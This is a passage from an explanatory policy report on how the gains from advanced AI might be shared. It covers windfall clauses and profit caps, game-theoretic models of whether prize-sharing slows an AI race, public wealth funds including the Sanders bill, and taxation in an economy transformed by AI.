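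Companies sometimes keep such promises voluntarily. O'Keefe and colleagues point to Google, which announced before its 2004 share offering that it would put about 1% of its equity and profits toward its foundation, and did so the next year. Giving up 80% is much harder than giving up 1%, although someone who gives up 80% of $15 billion still has $3 billion.

### Who could enforce the promises?

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who chooses the recipients |
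|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The fund that signs the contract with the company | The fund's managers, under rules nobody has agreed |
| OpenAI's 2019 profit cap | The nonprofit and the attorneys general | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation and the attorneys general | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic's trust | The company and large, long-standing shareholders | Nobody, since it distributes no money |
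| Anthropic founders' pledge | Probably nobody, unless they sign contracts | Each founder |

The people who are supposed to benefit are not in this table. A farmer in Malawi could not sue OpenAI for dropping its cap, and the two attorneys general who negotiated over it answer to voters in California and Delaware. They did preserve the nonprofit's oversight of the business, which it would have lost under OpenAI's first plan, so public law protected the charity better than the company's own promise did.

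A company could make a more durable promise by signing a contract with a fund that has its own board and lawyers. OpenAI's cap was easy to replace partly because the nonprofit that stood to receive the money also ran the business and needed investors to keep funding it. An independent fund would have no such reason to agree to a change. It could demand a fair price for giving up its rights, or it could refuse, in which case the company would have to persuade a court to release it from the contract.

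## Would sharing the winnings slow the race?

A promise to share very large profits might also make the race safer. In the Armstrong model, a developer cuts safety because losing is much worse than winning. If the winner must give much of the prize to causes that every developer values, winning is worth less and losing is less bad, so a developer gains less by taking risks to get ahead. Bova and colleagues used the model to work out how large this effect could be and whether developers would agree to such a promise.

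### How giving money away could buy safety

Bova and colleagues add two numbers to the Armstrong model. The first, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The second, e_wc, is how much developers mind money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. At e_wc = 0.2, a developer values a dollar given away as much as 80 cents it keeps.

If the AI works as intended, the winner gets 1 − τ from the part it keeps and τ(1 − e_wc) from its gifts, or 1 − τe_wc in total. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part the winner keeps and the same τ(1 − e_wc) from the gifts. The gap between winning and losing therefore shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Dividing this gap by the winner's total gives an effective enmity of e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc), which replaces e in the formula for the leader's safety, s = Δ/e.

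With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, and with e_wc at 0.2, the results are:

| Share given away | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 18% | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

When the winner gives away 80% of the prize, the runner-up gets 0.68 by staying behind a completely safe leader. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.8, which would give it slightly less than 0.68, so it lets the leader win. The leader still ends up more than three times better off than it would be without sharing, because it no longer faces a 75% chance of disaster.

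A clause that shares only a small part of the winnings could raise enormous sums for the public but hardly slow the race. The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested as an illustration would take 18% of the profits of a company whose profits equalled 10% of world output. In this example, that would lower the chance of disaster only from 75% to 71%. Complete safety in the example would require the winner to give away at least 79%, but the top rate they suggested is 50%.

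The effect also depends on how much developers care about the recipients. If they value a dollar given away at 50 cents, complete safety requires the winner to give away 86% of the prize. At 20 cents it requires 94%, and the leader is no better off than before. If they don't value the gifts at all, the leader's safety stays at 0.25 however much the winner gives. Nobody has measured these values, and 80 cents seems high for a company that answers to shareholders. Developers might care more about medical research than about cash for strangers, so the gifts that would slow the race most may not go to the people with the best claim to them.

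### When would developers sign?

Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target. Under such a contract, no developer can benefit from its rivals' promises without making any itself, so each one compares a pact that binds everyone with no pact.

Developers could sign a pact before they know who is ahead. In the earlier example with random capabilities between 0 and 0.8, two developers could each expect a payoff of 0.2 without a pact. If they agreed to give away the whole prize, neither would have a reason to cut safety, so both should sign if they value a dollar given away at 20 cents or more. With five developers, the expected payoff without a pact is 0.06, so 6 cents would be enough. In the model, developers have the most to gain from a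 pact when the race is most dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Firms in that position should welcome a binding pact.

The pact would not work if the leader left as soon as it knew it was ahead. Bova and colleagues find that the leader would rarely want to leave, and that learning everyone's position often makes developers more willing to sign. A leader that had promised to give away 100% might want to renegotiate because 79% would now be enough, but it would still prefer the original pact to none. The exception is a leader that would choose complete safety without a pact. The same leader would do so at an enmity of 0.2, where a pact to give away 80% would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.84.

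O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to share their winnings over time, but they considered only the cost of the gifts. Bova and colleagues also count the disaster that the pact would prevent, so a company's choice depends on how likely its directors think that disaster is. If they put the danger at 1% and value each dollar given away at 80 cents, they should refuse to give away more than 5% of the prize, even if the pact removed the danger completely.

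An assurance contract is also fragile, because if one developer refuses, none of the others are bound. China alone has dozens of competitive AI companies, and someone could found another next year. The example suggests that an unconditional promise would be sturdier. If the leader alone promised to give away 80%, whatever its rival did, losing would still matter less to the runner-up. The leader could then raise its safety to 0.625 without prompting the runner-up to challenge it, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 37.5%. If only the runner-up made the promise, the leader's safety would barely change. A promise from the leader is therefore worth having even if other developers refuse, provided they care where the leader's money goes.

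### Sharing the prize with the runner-up

A developer that doesn't care about charity would still care about money it received itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, examines a race between two countries in which the winner shares its gains with the runner-up. The country that deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π, the AI works as intended and is worth V, of which the runner-up gets a share S. Otherwise, each country loses D.

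The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the runner-up's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Each country therefore deploys as soon as V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the AI has an 80% chance of working as intended, and a disaster would cost each country $20 trillion. If the winner takes everything, both countries are ready to deploy once the AI is worth $1.25 trillion. But the leader loses money on average unless the AI is worth at least $6.25 trillion, and the two countries together lose money on average unless it is worth at least $11.25 trillion. The paper calls the range from $1.25 trillion to $6.25 trillion the "suicide region," because fear of losing the race makes a country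 deploy at an expected loss.

Giving the runner-up a large enough share eliminates this region. The countries wait until deployment benefits them jointly if that share is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 44% in this example. The required share rises toward half as the possible disaster gets worse.

Liability works on the leader's costs instead. The leader deposits money before deployment and forfeits it if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows. A penalty that depended on an existential disaster would be useless because "there will be no one alive to pay out." The paper's formula treats the chance of forfeiting the deposit as equal to the chance of a disaster. With no sharing, the deposit would then have to be twice D, since the leader's decision puts both countries at risk. That is $40 trillion here, about a third of a year's world output.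 The paper accepts that nobody could pay so much, but a smaller deposit still helps, and sharing greatly reduces the amount needed:

| Runner-up's share | Value at which countries deploy without a deposit | Deposit needed to make them wait for $11.25 trillion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $1.25 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 25% | $2.5 trillion | $17.5 trillion |
| 40% | $6.25 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 44% | $11.25 trillion | None |

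Sharing could also make monitoring safer. A country that sees its rival is years from finishing has time to be careful. But if it sees that the rival is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. A guaranteed share would reduce that pressure by making defeat less frightening.

Gan's model gives a similar result for companies. If three developers split half of the commercial prize equally, whatever order they finish in, half as much of the industry's value depends on speed. They then cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Giving that half to the public instead would slow them less, because the losers would receive nothing. Even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, the risk would be 12%, twice as high as under a common limit on research.

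However, payments between rivals don't make the distribution fair. A deal that gave the United States 56% of the gains and China 44% might prevent a disaster, but it would leave nothing for anyone else. Companies that pooled their profits would also have less reason to compete on price, so antitrust authorities would probably object.

### Power, distrust and lost effort

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize and that one part is as good as another. This is true of money, but not of military power or the fame of being first. If money made up half the value of winning in their model and power the rest, giving away all the money would mean giving away 50% of the prize, and the leader's safety would rise only to 0.45. A government could share its AI revenue with a rival, but it would hardly hand over half of its military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether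 the winner would gain decisive power over the losers. If it wouldn't, more of the prize is money, and sharing could improve safety more.

Some developers also race because they distrust their rivals. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first would reduce its expected loss from a disaster by $2 trillion, more than the $1 trillion deployment would cost. It would want to go first even if the AI earned nothing, so sharing the earnings would not stop it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this motive the saviour premium and cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who justify building AI this way. Independent safety tests that both sides trusted would weaken this motive more than money could.

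Sharing the winnings also requires someone who can make the winner pay. An American court can enforce a contract against an American company, but no court could collect 44% of the gains from a superpower that won the race. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that both prize-sharing and liability need an authority with the power to coerce, and that no such authority exists worldwide. He proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange deals between developers to share data and compute, and spend its fees on safety research. Developers would join because the deals were profitable, but the deals would also speed up development. The plan would backfire if too much of the research it funded made AI more capable instead of safer.

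A smaller prize may discourage useful work as well as haste. Suppose a $1 trillion project has a 30% chance of earning $5 trillion, for an expected revenue of $1.5 trillion. If the winner had to give away half, investors could expect only $750 billion and would refuse to fund the project. That would be good if the project was likely to end in disaster, but bad if it would have safely produced new medicines. Bova and colleagues' model omits this effect because it treats each developer's capability as fixed. The effect is easier to see in the race between countries. If they had to split the benefits equally, neither would ever deploy, since each could get the same benefits by letting the other pay the $1 trillion.

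### A theory without a test

No known experiment or real case has tested whether sharing the prize slows an AI race. OpenAI capped its profits, but its rivals made no such promise, and it dropped the cap after six years. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other contests, cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. In their own online race, Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary how the prize was divided, and Pham and colleagues kept the same rule when they had language models play it.

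A small change to that game would test this. In a nine-round race under the highest risk cap, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe can expect 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. If the winner received 55 points of the prize and the loser 45, the same choice would bring just under 59, so the player would no longer gain by it. People might not follow these incentives so closely, though, since raising the risk cap from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to their choices in the original experiment.

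## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

If the public owned shares in the AI companies, it would have a legal claim on their profits from the start, and perhaps a vote on what they do. Shares are harder to take back than a promise to share profits, which a company can drop, as OpenAI dropped its profit cap. Governments often hold such shares through a public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, which holds assets for citizens and may pay them dividends. Laws define how these funds get their money, and when and why a government may take it out (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

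### How Alaska and Norway use their oil money

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, and Schena puts its value at $91 billion. Each year the legislature can take out about 5% of the fund's average value over several years. It spends most of this on public services and pays the rest as an equal dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and it is $1,200 this year.

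Politics affects the dividend as much as investment returns do. Five percent of $91 billion is about $4.6 billion, or $6,100 for each of Alaska's 740,000 people. If 620,000 of them receive $1,200 each, the dividend uses only a sixth of that money. The rest helps pay for schools and police in a state with no income tax.

Norway takes a larger share of its oil wealth and pays its citizens no dividend. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns direct stakes in oil fields, and holds two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. The government puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund now worth around $2 trillion, more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Over time, the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it estimates at 3% a year, and that money goes into the national budget. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in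 any listed company, so it has little power over the companies it invests in.

### Why AI shares are not like oil

Sanders points to the oil funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents for a public stake in AI. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a policy blog post, that AI companies are very different from the oil industry. An oil field cannot move to another country, and the state can charge for permission to drill. Oil also keeps its value whichever company pumps it. An AI company worth $1 trillion could lose most of that if a rival released a much better model or an open-weight model did the same work for a tenth of the price.

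A fund that owned half of every leading company would not have to guess which one will win. It would still lose money if a Chinese company won, or if competition wiped out the whole group's profits. With that much competition, citizens would at least gain from lower prices as customers.

An owner of competing companies also has different incentives from an owner of just one. Suppose OpenAI could cut its prices and earn $10 billion more, at a cost to Anthropic of $15 billion. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the cut, but a fund that owned half of each company would lose $2.5 billion overall, gaining $5 billion from OpenAI and losing $7.5 billion from Anthropic. The fund would also have less reason to hurry either company, since it would get half the profits whichever one built powerful AI first. Public ownership could therefore slow the race, but partly by weakening the competition that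 has kept AI cheap.

Alaska and Norway invest their oil money in other assets so that they will still have an income when the oil runs out or its price falls. A fund that held only AI shares would be much riskier, but it could act as insurance against job losses. If AI replaces millions of workers, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the shares would pay most when people most needed the money. If AI disappoints, the fund will pay little, but more people will still have their jobs. The insurance would fail if cheap open-weight models replaced workers without making any company rich.

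### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate in June 2026. It would tax companies in newly issued shares, giving the government half of each company. A company with a billion shares worth $1,000 each would give the fund another billion shares. The company would still be worth $1 trillion, but each share would be worth $500. Every existing owner's percentage would halve, so the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI would fall from 26% to 13%.

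The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI businesses. Those businesses include large data centers, their chips and other equipment, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training methods improved, which addresses one weakness of fixed thresholds. Both Nvidia and OpenAI would pay, so the fund would collect some of the rent that a tax on model developers alone would miss.

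AI companies that also have other businesses would have to split in two. Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from search, maps and advertising. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. Deciding what to separate would also be difficult, because Google's search engine now writes many of its answers with AI. The bill also forbids businesses in any other industry from holding an AI company. Read literally, that might force Microsoft to give up its 27% stake in OpenAI. But data centers and models both count as AI businesses, so a cloud provider could keep its own models and continue to favor them over its rivals' models.

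A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the speaker of the House. One seat would go to a representative of labor and another to someone who has managed a large public or institutional fund. Others would go to people with experience in AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years afterward.

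The commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives as it could on each company's board. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. Its representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this hurt the company's profits. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

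The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to pass a separate law to spend the money, and it could send out smaller checks or none, as Alaska's legislature does when it needs the money for something else.

### Smaller stakes and vaguer plans

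OpenAI had proposed its own Public Wealth Fund two months earlier, in a document released on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy, The Decoder reported. This mix would make it safer than a fund that held only AI shares, but it would protect people less if AI took their jobs. The returns could go directly to citizens. OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

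Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) later described a possible arrangement in which AI companies would donate shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Industry sources guessed in June that the stake would be between 1% and 5%. The administration would probably need approval from Congress or have to hold the shares through another government-linked body. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested 5% from each leading AI company. The Sanders bill also quotes Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported four days later that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake in Anthropic.

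Trump has sounded interested but hasn't committed himself. In June, he spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. In an interview published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing them. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He said the government had made about $60 billion from its 10% stake in Intel.

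Schena counts 30 such investments since January 2025, worth $27 billion. The income from them goes back to the government and isn't set aside for any particular purpose. A stake in an AI company held the same way would give a laid-off translator nothing unless Congress also passed a law to help her.

Foreign governments already own parts of the American developers. Abu Dhabi's state fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, while Qatar's and Singapore's funds joined a $13 billion investment in Anthropic, according to a July study by IE University in Spain. These funds paid for their shares, which gave the companies money to build with, but under Sanders's tax the companies would receive nothing.

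In *A Piece of the Machine*, British member of Parliament Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when companies profit from public money, infrastructure or data. As with an oil license, the government would charge for something scarce that it controls. Electricity is the clearest example. Byrne reports that Microsoft has been offered grid connections as late as 2033, and that another 315 data center projects have applied for connections.

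Suppose an earlier connection is worth £500 million to a data center and the government asks for a fifth of that in shares. If all 315 projects accepted, the fund would hold £31.5 billion, and a 5% payout would give each person in Britain about £23 a year. Byrne expects some applications to be speculative or duplicates, so the real figure would be lower. His plan would probably harm investment less than a tax, since companies would get something valuable in return. However, it cannot give the public a share of the profits that American developers make elsewhere.

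### How much would each person get?

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that its fund would be worth $7 trillion. That implies $14 trillion of AI businesses, about five times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the fund would therefore be shares in chip companies, cloud companies and the AI businesses of firms such as Google. Nobody can precisely value an AI business that is still part of a larger company.

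With 340 million Americans and a payout of 5% a year, the proposals would produce very different sums:

| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payout per American |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% of all the companies Sanders would tax | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $138 billion | $20 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $63 billion | $9 |
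| 5% of OpenAI at its April value of $852 billion | $43 billion | $6 |

The $1.25 trillion is the valuation at which OpenAI was trying to raise money in December. All the covered companies together would have to be worth $140 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year, for a 5% stake in them to pay $1,030 a person. At today's values a small stake is mostly symbolic, though it might be worth having if AI companies grew that large.

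Sanders's transfer would considerably reduce wealth inequality. If Americans own all the covered companies in proportion to their general wealth, the average household in the bottom half would lose at most $3,200 worth of shares and gain a claim on $54,000 of the fund. The average household in the top tenth would lose about $318,000 and gain the same $54,000. Nobody could sell their part of the fund, though, so a family that needed $10,000 for an operation would have to wait for the fund's checks.

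### Where would the cash come from?

Sanders told reporters that the payouts would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. A 5% payout would require $350 billion a year. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends altogether, about as much as all S&P 500 companies paid in 2025. If dividends came to 1% of the shares' value, each American would get $206.

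The commission could press companies to pay larger dividends. But that would leave them less money to spend on compute, and Anthropic has already promised to spend $900 billion. Someone who wants to slow AI development might see lower spending on compute as an advantage.

Selling shares would be the other way to raise cash. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell any, but the bill states only that no payout may require a sale. If the companies were unprofitable and paid no dividends, the commission could still make the payments by selling 5% of its shares every year. Its stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years, and it would then lose its power to block decisions.

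If AI valuations halved, a 5% payout would drop from $1,030 to $515, and families who had come to rely on the money would feel the loss. Sanders's office points out that if the shares fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government," which is true in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares. The bill prevents one expensive response to a fall by forbidding the use of the fund to rescue failing AI companies, though a future Congress could repeal that rule.

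### Can a government regulate companies it owns?

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it restrains AI companies. Suppose it blocks the release of a dangerous model and the developer's value falls by $200 billion. A public fund with half the shares would lose $100 billion, and if it paid out 5% of its value, the payout would fall by about $15 per person. If the fund held only 5% of the shares, the payout would fall by about $1.50. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that even a 5% stake raises questions about regulatory conflicts.

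Governments already have a milder version of this conflict because they tax profits. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury gets up to 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. If it also owned half the company, its claim would rise to about 60 cents. Ownership would also make the conflict easier for voters to see. Candidates in Alaska have campaigned on paying bigger dividends, and an American president could be tempted to approve a risky model just before an election.

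Norway deals with the problem by having one part of the government own its Equinor shares and a separate agency oversee safety on oil platforms. Sanders's bill would similarly leave safety regulation to other agencies, and it allows the fund's representatives to put safety ahead of profit. But the commission would also have to keep the companies solvent. If newcomers and open-weight developers drove down AI prices, the fund would shrink, so the government would have a new reason to keep them out.

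A company might give shares away for the same reason. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, giving away a 5% stake in OpenAI would cost its shareholders about $63 billion. If that prevented rules that would have cut the company's value by 10%, it would save them $125 billion. Each member of the public would receive $9 and might lose protections worth far more.

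### Who would control the votes?

Sanders wants the public to have a say in AI as well as a share of the money. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI, which his bill would provide through the commission. But the public would not vote on anything itself. It would depend on the seven commissioners, and the president would choose them from lists written by the leaders of Congress.

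If the president's party controlled both houses, its leaders would write every list and could fill four seats, a majority, with loyal party members. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies with similar protections while lawsuits over the firings continued.

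Rival AI developers offer protection against a seizure of power. A commission with half the votes in every leading developer would weaken that protection, and the danger grows as AI becomes more powerful. The fund could hold shares without votes, but then it would do nothing to make AI companies accountable, and accountability is the part of the plan Sanders values most.

The bill also limits the commission's power to slow AI down, which Sanders says the public must be able to do. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates "the competitive conduct of such companies." A court could easily decide that this bars it from voting for slower development at every company at once. The clause protects customers from a government-run cartel, but it also removes the main advantage a common owner would have in stopping a race, which is that it could slow all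 the companies together so that none fell behind.

### Would investors still pay for AI?

A surprise tax on existing shares cannot discourage investments that people have already made. But under Sanders's tax, a company would also have to give the fund an equal number of free shares each time it issued new ones.

Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data center. If the data center adds exactly $10 billion to the company's value, the fund's half rises from $500 billion to $505 billion. The new investors need shares worth $10 billion, so the older private shareholders are left with $495 billion, a loss of $5 billion. They would agree to the sale only if the data center added at least $20 billion. Borrowing the money would avoid the problem, but debt is dangerous for a company that does not yet make a profit. Shares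 issued as pay to employees would also trigger the tax.

The fund could pay for its matching shares instead. Norway similarly pays its part of the costs in oil fields it partly owns, and oil companies have continued to invest there despite a 78% tax. If the fund did this, taxpayers would have to provide the money and could lose it.

The $200 million threshold would hurt growing companies. A startup worth $4 billion with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but if it signed another $2 million contract, its shareholders would lose $2 billion. The bill treats companies under common control as one, so a startup could not avoid the tax by splitting into smaller companies with the same owners. It might refuse customers or delay new products to stay below the threshold. A tax that rose gradually with sales would avoid the jump, although investors would still expect to lose part of the gains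 from any great success.

Companies could also try to avoid the tax by leaving the United States. The bill would generally treat a foreign company that bought an American AI company as American if the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of the new company. It would do the same if managers ran the new company mainly from the United States and it still had significant business there. Companies with substantial operations in their new home country would be exempt. A company that underpaid the tax would have to hand over 60% of its shares instead of 50%. These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to avoid the tax by becoming a foreign company, but they would not stop its researchers from founding a company in Canada or customers from switching to a Chinese model.

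Some opponents object to taking shares on principle, and The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists property rights first among the counterarguments. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but not for what it collects in taxes. Sanders's bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity. The companies would almost certainly ask the courts whether taking half of a business counts as a tax, and the ruling is hard to predict because Congress has never tried a tax like this.

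### What the public and the new Congress want

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the public. A random half read that Sanders had proposed it, and the others read only that "a Senator" had.

| Response | Senator not named (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
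|---|---:|---:|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Support was 69% among the 849 people who saw the version without Sanders's name, and 64% among those who saw the version with it. The five-point difference could be chance, because the margin of error for each half is about four points. Most news reports used the 69% figure, and The Next Web wrongly attributed it to all 1,690 people. Without his name, 81% of adults under 30 supported the plan, compared with 62% of those aged 65 or over.

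A clear majority supported the idea, but most of them only somewhat. The question did not mention possible payments, which might have raised support, or the effect on investment and pensions, which might have lowered it. It also had no "not sure" option, which 33% chose in the same survey's question about why AI companies propose regulations. In Britain, a May poll by King's College London that Byrne cites found that 65% of people think the benefits of AI will go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% expect them to be shared fairly.

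The November midterms slightly improved the plan's chances. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where he can hold hearings. On December 2, he declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, which had no legal effect. He plans to bring back his proposed ban on superintelligence in January, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The wealth fund bill, however, will expire with the old Congress unless someone reintroduces it. Because it is a tax, it would have to start in the House, and in the Senate it would normally go to the finance committee, which Sanders will not chair. It would then need the signature of Trump, who has described something closer to OpenAI's gift than to Sanders's tax.

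## Could taxes and income support share the gains?

Without owning AI companies, a government can still collect part of what they earn through taxes. But rich countries raise much of their money from taxes on wages. If AI replaces workers, governments could lose that revenue just as more people need help.

### Why budgets could come under strain

Suppose a country's workers earn $60 billion a year and its capital owners earn $40 billion. The government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%, and spends everything it collects. AI then puts half the workers out of a job, and the government replaces half of their old pay.

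| Billions of dollars | Before | Half the workers lose their jobs, no growth | Half lose their jobs, economy doubles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 70 | 140 |
| Tax revenue | 21 | 18 | 36 |
| Old spending plus support | 21 | 36 | 36 |

Without growth, revenue falls by $3 billion while the support costs $15 billion, so most of the shortfall comes from the new spending. If the economy doubles and the remaining workers earn twice as much, revenue covers all spending, provided schools, hospitals and the army cost no more than before. If their costs doubled too, the government would need $57 billion and be $21 billion short.

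The gap between the two tax rates is realistic. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that the US government would collect about 15% of the capital income that AI brought to the richest fifth of households. Those households now pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax.

Higher taxes on wages would not solve the problem for long. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a flat tax on wages could raise. The maximum is L/(1 + εL) of national output, where L is labor's share of income and ε is the elasticity that measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. At ε = 0.5, that is 46% of output if workers receive 60% of income, 26% if they receive 30%, and less than 10% if they receive 10%.

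However, tax revenue can still grow even if it becomes a smaller share of a much larger economy. Dynan and colleagues start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of a year's output now to 175% in thirty years. In their harshest scenario, AI raises annual growth by one percentage point, leaves about 6% of workers without jobs, and sends all the extra income to wealthy owners of capital. Debt still ends up 49 percentage points lower than in the official projection. It would be 94 points lower if the richest fifth received the extra income through wages as well as investments, so the shift to capital roughly halves the reduction in debt.

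These estimates include no new help for people who lose their jobs. They also assume that much government spending grows more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory because politicians have usually let spending grow as fast as the economy. Powerful AI could also eliminate far more than the 6% of jobs lost in these estimates.

### What could governments tax instead of wages?

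| Tax base | What it hits | What it misses | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profit | Profits that companies report | Companies that spend their revenue on growth | Reporting profits in low-tax countries |
| Excess profit | Rent from market power or scarcity | Ordinary returns on capital | Presenting rent as a reward for risk |
| Capital gains | Rising share prices, once owners sell | Owners who never sell | Borrowing against shares and holding them until death |
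| Wealth | What rich people own, sold or not | Fortunes below the threshold | Moving away or undervaluing private companies |
| Consumption | Spending, whatever income pays for it | Profits that owners reinvest | Buying abroad or off the books |
| Automated labor | Machines that replace workers | Machines that the law fails to define | Relabeling machines or importing what they make |
| AI use | AI services sold to customers | Free or privately run models | Running an open-weight model at home |
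| Compute | Chips and data centers | Profits that come from software | Building data centers abroad |

Corporate tax can collect little or nothing from a fast-growing AI company. If a company has $50 billion left after running costs and spends it all on chips, it may report no taxable profit that year, because American law lets businesses deduct such equipment immediately. Companies can also report profits in tax havens. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a remedy from the tax expert David Gamage, who would tax companies where their customers are. If 40% of a company's sales were in the United States, the country would tax 40% of its worldwide profit, wherever the company reported it.

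Economists like taxes on excess profit because, in theory, they don't discourage investment. Suppose a government taxes all the money a company takes out of a project at 50% and pays half of all the money it puts in. A $10 billion project then costs investors $5 billion. If it returns $30 billion, they keep $15 billion, so they triple their money, as they would without the tax. If it fails, the government loses $5 billion, which few voters would support. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the method requires the government to share losses as fully as gains, which is hard to do in practice.

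A founder whose shares rise in value by $10 billion owes no capital gains tax until she sells. She can live on loans secured by the shares, and when she dies, American law wipes out the taxable gain for her heirs. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, would end this exemption at death and raise the top income tax and corporate tax rates to earlier levels. He calculates that existing taxes apply to about 60% of the inflation-adjusted economic income of the richest 0.1%. If so, governments could collect much more without creating a tax on AI.

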